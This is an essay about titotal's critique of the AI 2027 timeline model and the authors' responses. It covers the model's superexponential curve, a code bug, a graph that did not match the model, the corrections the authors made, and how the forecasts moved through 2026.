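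The time this curve takes to reach infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would take 44 months to reach 15-minute tasks and one more month to reach infinity. A Reddit user ran the program with that starting value, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the exponential runs still depend on the starting horizon.

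The required horizon hardly matters either. Lifland's is ten years, 80 times Jurkovic's six weeks. That difference would add 28 months with exponential growth, but it adds less than eight on the superexponential curve.

| Months from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 2.7 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
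| 36 | 9 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about 5 working years) |
| 45 | 22 hours | 256 hours | infinite |

(These figures leave out the extra speed from AI doing research, which brings every date forward.)

The horizon becomes infinite at *T*₀ divided by the reduction, so the date depends heavily on the choice of 10%. A 5% reduction would put it at 90 months and a 20% reduction at 22.5 months. The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, with no reason given. titotal thought this omission more serious than the lack of uncertainty in the starting horizon.

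The authors answered the point about nanoseconds in December 2025. They argued that how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This reply is coherent. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, working back gives a first doubling of 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and the horizon would take 163 years to reach infinity. But the reply doesn't help anyone choose between 5% and 20%, and if the program behaves sensibly only when two settings are changed together, it should adjust the second automatically.

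### Faults in the code and the graph

In the model, AI already speeds up AI research by a factor of about 1.1, and the factor reaches 8.5 (Lifland's estimate) when the superhuman coder arrives. To test this, titotal ran the calculation backwards. The result implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated the speedup from AI at 3% to 30%. For earlier years the factor fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

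titotal blamed an unjustified equation, but Lifland later traced the problem to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program took the geometric mean of the two factors. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the gain above normal speed.

$$\sqrt{1.1\times8.5}\approx3.06\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad1+\sqrt{0.1\times7.5}\approx1.87$$

At the halfway point, research in the model ran at three times normal speed when it should have run at less than twice normal speed. Fixing this error alone made the median arrival date nine months later.

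The authors preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and then adds time for the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the program used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the curve. The curve implied, with 80% confidence, that AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland's own range was September 2025 to January 2031.

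The curve also depended on the authors' guess that scores would level off at 2.0, above the 1.5 they expected from the best human. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve flattened almost at once, which would mean that AI never matches the best human. The authors replied that this fit has a ceiling of about 0.5, although known solutions already score 1.0. They were right to reject it, and titotal did not believe it either. He used it to show that the data could not establish where the curve would level off.

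He also found that a graph on the scenario's website did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph placed the newest system at 30 minutes when the correct figure was 15, and it left out the two oldest systems, which fitted the curve badly. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario for readability, had posted a version of the graph and cited new test results as support. Kokotajlo had done the same, but added that it was far too early to tell.

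Lifland said he had drawn a simplified curve and run out of time to replace it. In December the authors reported a further bug in the curve and apologised. They added that it rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the real model would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for an early date. They may be right, but readers need to see the model's actual curve if they are to judge the forecast by its graph.

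### What the authors conceded

titotal had shown Lifland the critique before publishing it, and he released the code for his own graphs. He made mistakes too. He accused the authors of leaving their RE-Bench dates out of the write-up, then withdrew the charge and apologised when they pointed to the table that listed them.

Lifland, writing for himself and Kokotajlo, replied within days. He thanked titotal and awarded him $500 under a bounty programme the authors had already advertised. The full response followed in December.

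| Criticism | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| The website's graph did not come from the model | Apologised and added real runs of the model |
| The research speed-up gives impossible values for the past | Found and fixed the bug |
| The RE-Bench stage serves no purpose | Largely agreed, and dropped it from their next model |
| The 10% reduction had no uncertainty | Had already added some in an update that June |
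| The "exponential" runs also speed up, because AI helps with research | Reworded the write-up |
| Little justifies superexponential growth | Disagreed, and later gave it more weight |
| The model is too complicated for 11 data points | Disagreed |

In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo said the critique was not strong enough to change their overall median significantly. Lifland later edited the comment to say that a significant change was now plausible. By December the authors had calculated the effect of every correction prompted by titotal and Peter Johnson, an earlier critic who also received $500, and of a few small fixes of their own. With Lifland's settings, the median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

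That median comes from one method, whereas the first reply was about the authors' overall judgement. But Lifland's overall median for AGI also moved, from 2031 in April to 2033 in July, and the AI Futures Project attributes the change partly to corrections to the model. The first reply was therefore too confident, and it would have been safer to promise a new number once the corrections were made.

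titotal's critique directly accounts for nine months of the 27-month shift. The effects of separate fixes need not add up neatly, but much of the rest probably came from Johnson, who never wrote a long post and is far less well known.

A 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 still supports the authors' claim that the possibility should be taken seriously. The correction would barely change an estimate of extinction risk by 2100, but it should lower an estimate for 2030 by almost half if extinction that soon requires a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 and nothing else changes.

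### Should growth keep speeding up?

The authors were more convinced of superexponential growth after the exchange. They had offered four arguments for it in April, and titotal challenged each one.

The AI 2027 authors dropped their claim that the shrinking delay between finishing an AI system and releasing it was a sign of acceleration. titotal showed that it was evidence against acceleration. If older systems were finished well before their release, progress between them and the newest ones took longer than the release dates suggest.

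Another argument relied on the faster doubling since 2024. titotal thought this could equally be a temporary burst or a new steady rate, and the authors agreed that the speedup was weak evidence.

The AI 2027 authors put more weight on the idea that long tasks resemble one another. Someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, because both require planning and noticing mistakes. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks than long ones.

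Their main argument in December was that an AI better than people at everything would have no limit on its horizon, since it could complete any task that a person could, however long. If AI reaches that level with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show that the faster growth had started in 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

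Lifland accepts much of this. On AXRP he called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. He had estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. The estimates suggested that the formula speeds up too early, while horizons are still short. He kept the formula because he had found nothing better that was as simple, and he gave superexponential growth a probability of about 90% in the group's next model.

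titotal showed how little the data constrain the choice. He fitted METR's 11 data points with the authors' type of curve and with another that also bends upward and has the same number of adjustable parameters. The two fits were almost equally good. By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, with superhuman coders arriving in under a year, in ten years or never. The authors said this section would have been at home on their own blog.

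### The word "bad"

titotal called the timeline models "bad" in his title. thezvi, who praised the substance of the critique, thought the word served only to lower the model's standing among people who read no further. Neel Nanda, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, defended it. titotal had already discussed the details with the authors in private, Nanda said, and the post was meant to tell everyone else that a prestigious model did not deserve its prestige.

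One commenter accused thezvi of a double standard, arguing that *AI 2027* also set out to change what people take seriously, and did so with a gripping story, which works as well for false claims as for true ones. A defender who had helped make *AI 2027* replied that nothing in it was as crude as calling an opponent's work bad. Others suggested that a title may attack a work if the title gives the reason, and this persuaded the first commenter to give the norm some support.

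A title that gave the reason would also have served titotal better. It could have told readers that the curve reaches infinity from any starting point, instead of giving only his verdict that the model is "bad".

thezvi also listed titotal's other posts, many of them sceptical of AI claims, and hinted that he might have an axe to grind. That could be a reason to check his work closely, but anyone can add up the geometric series.

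### Must a critic offer a better model?

titotal declined to offer a forecast of his own. He objected to people basing life decisions on what he called "shoddy toy models", and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that theirs was still the best timeline model available and challenged others to improve on it.

Even the best available model may not be worth using. One commenter cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and thought having no formal model would have been better. Another wrote that nobody should judge an analysis relative to other analyses.

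Lifland's strongest reply was that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines. Law school, for example, requires a large sacrifice now for benefits over a whole career. Refusing to think about timelines amounts to assuming that they are long, while avoiding every such commitment amounts to assuming that they might be short. He also pointed out that titotal never said how likely he thought AGI was by 2030.

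Both sides have a point, because titotal both identified errors in the model and advised people not to act on short timelines. A critic can show that a program contains a mistake, or that a curve ignores its starting point, without offering an alternative. But the advice is good only if short timelines are unlikely or acting on them has serious downsides, so titotal should have given readers at least a rough probability to support it. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, suggested a workable compromise in which people consult many different models, including some where progress stalls, and give *AI 2027*'s very little weight.

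### Fame and review

titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail. He changed his mind when it kept spreading. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and a video about it drew millions of views. thezvi complained that titotal was judging the model by the standards of physics, which no AI forecast could meet. The authors said that the scenario had gone viral and the timeline model had not.

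The distinction is fair, but the scenario had a year in its name, and its website linked to the model as part of the research behind it. A forum post and a work with a million readers should meet the same standard of accuracy, but writers with a large audience have a greater duty to state their work's limits and publicise its corrections, because few of their readers will see the critique. Lifland had hesitated to add a prominent warning that the forecast relied on guesswork because he feared that some readers would then dismiss it as useless. He conceded that this might be motivated reasoning, and the authors later added the warning.

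Tyler Cowen cited the critique as proof that arguments about AI doom need traditional peer review. thezvi replied that a detailed public critique followed by corrections *is* peer review. But the critique came after *AI 2027* had reached its audience, and the earlier review had missed the problems. The authors had said that hundreds of people reviewed the text of *AI 2027*. One author now admitted that almost none of these reviewers had looked at the timeline write-up, although they had been sent it. The authors had also asked forecasters to review it, but mainly to estimate the inputs, and nobody raised titotal's objections. The model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

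An author who reports how many people reviewed a work should also say which parts the reviewers read. One reviewer paid to run the program backwards could have found the research speed-up bug before publication.

### The forecasts in 2026

In December 2025 the authors released a new model, and several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predicted date for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 that some reports wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, and that some compared the old mode with a new median. It added that several attributed the numbers on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though they were labeled as coming from Lifland's settings.

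These errors can make a change of mind look much larger than it was. Someone who compared the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's new median for AGI, the start of 2035, would see a delay of about eight years, although his own median had moved by about four. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or new modes. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings.

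The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was a new version of METR's measurements. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, so the new dates can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

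By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put actual progress at about 70–90% of the speed that *AI 2027* had predicted. The AI Futures Project said its timelines were slightly shorter again and that it was somewhat more confident in them. It now combined three methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive. One was based on how much AI speeds up programmers and depended far less on the shape of a superexponential curve. The new forecasts also assumed that companies would move as fast as technically possible, so a delay caused by regulation would not count against the forecasts.

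If the pace stayed at 70–90%, the superhuman coder that the story places in March 2027 would arrive between about May and December of that year. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the easier milestone was later than that. The 70–90% figure covers the opening of the story, in which AI gradually gets better at coding. It is weak evidence about the explosive part, which had yet to begin in October 2026.

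### Why the outcome will not settle it

The original model gave a 55% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave 30%. If one arrives by then, many people will say that the original model was right, and the evidence would favour it by about 1.8 to 1 despite its known mistakes. If none arrives, the evidence would favour the corrected version by about 1.6 to 1. Neither outcome could show that the bug was good modelling or whether 10% was a sensible number.

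Early measurements do not distinguish the curves well either. After a year, the curve that doubles every 4.5 months and the one that goes to infinity are only about 20 minutes apart. The measured doubling time also depends on the start date. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February gives a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. The authors also counted from the timeline model's publication in April and got about four months, which matches the faster recent trend, but they had used an interval of 3.2 months instead of the correct 4.2. The corrected doubling time is 5.3 months, between the two trends.

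Agreeing about the measurements might not change either side's mind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that people can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are weak evidence about AGI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

Speaking on AXRP, Lifland suggested a more direct test. AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. If horizons are heading toward infinity, that decline should become gentler, because systems will be getting better at the skills long tasks need. He said this did not seem to be happening yet. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and the best systems were already close to the limit of what those tasks can measure.
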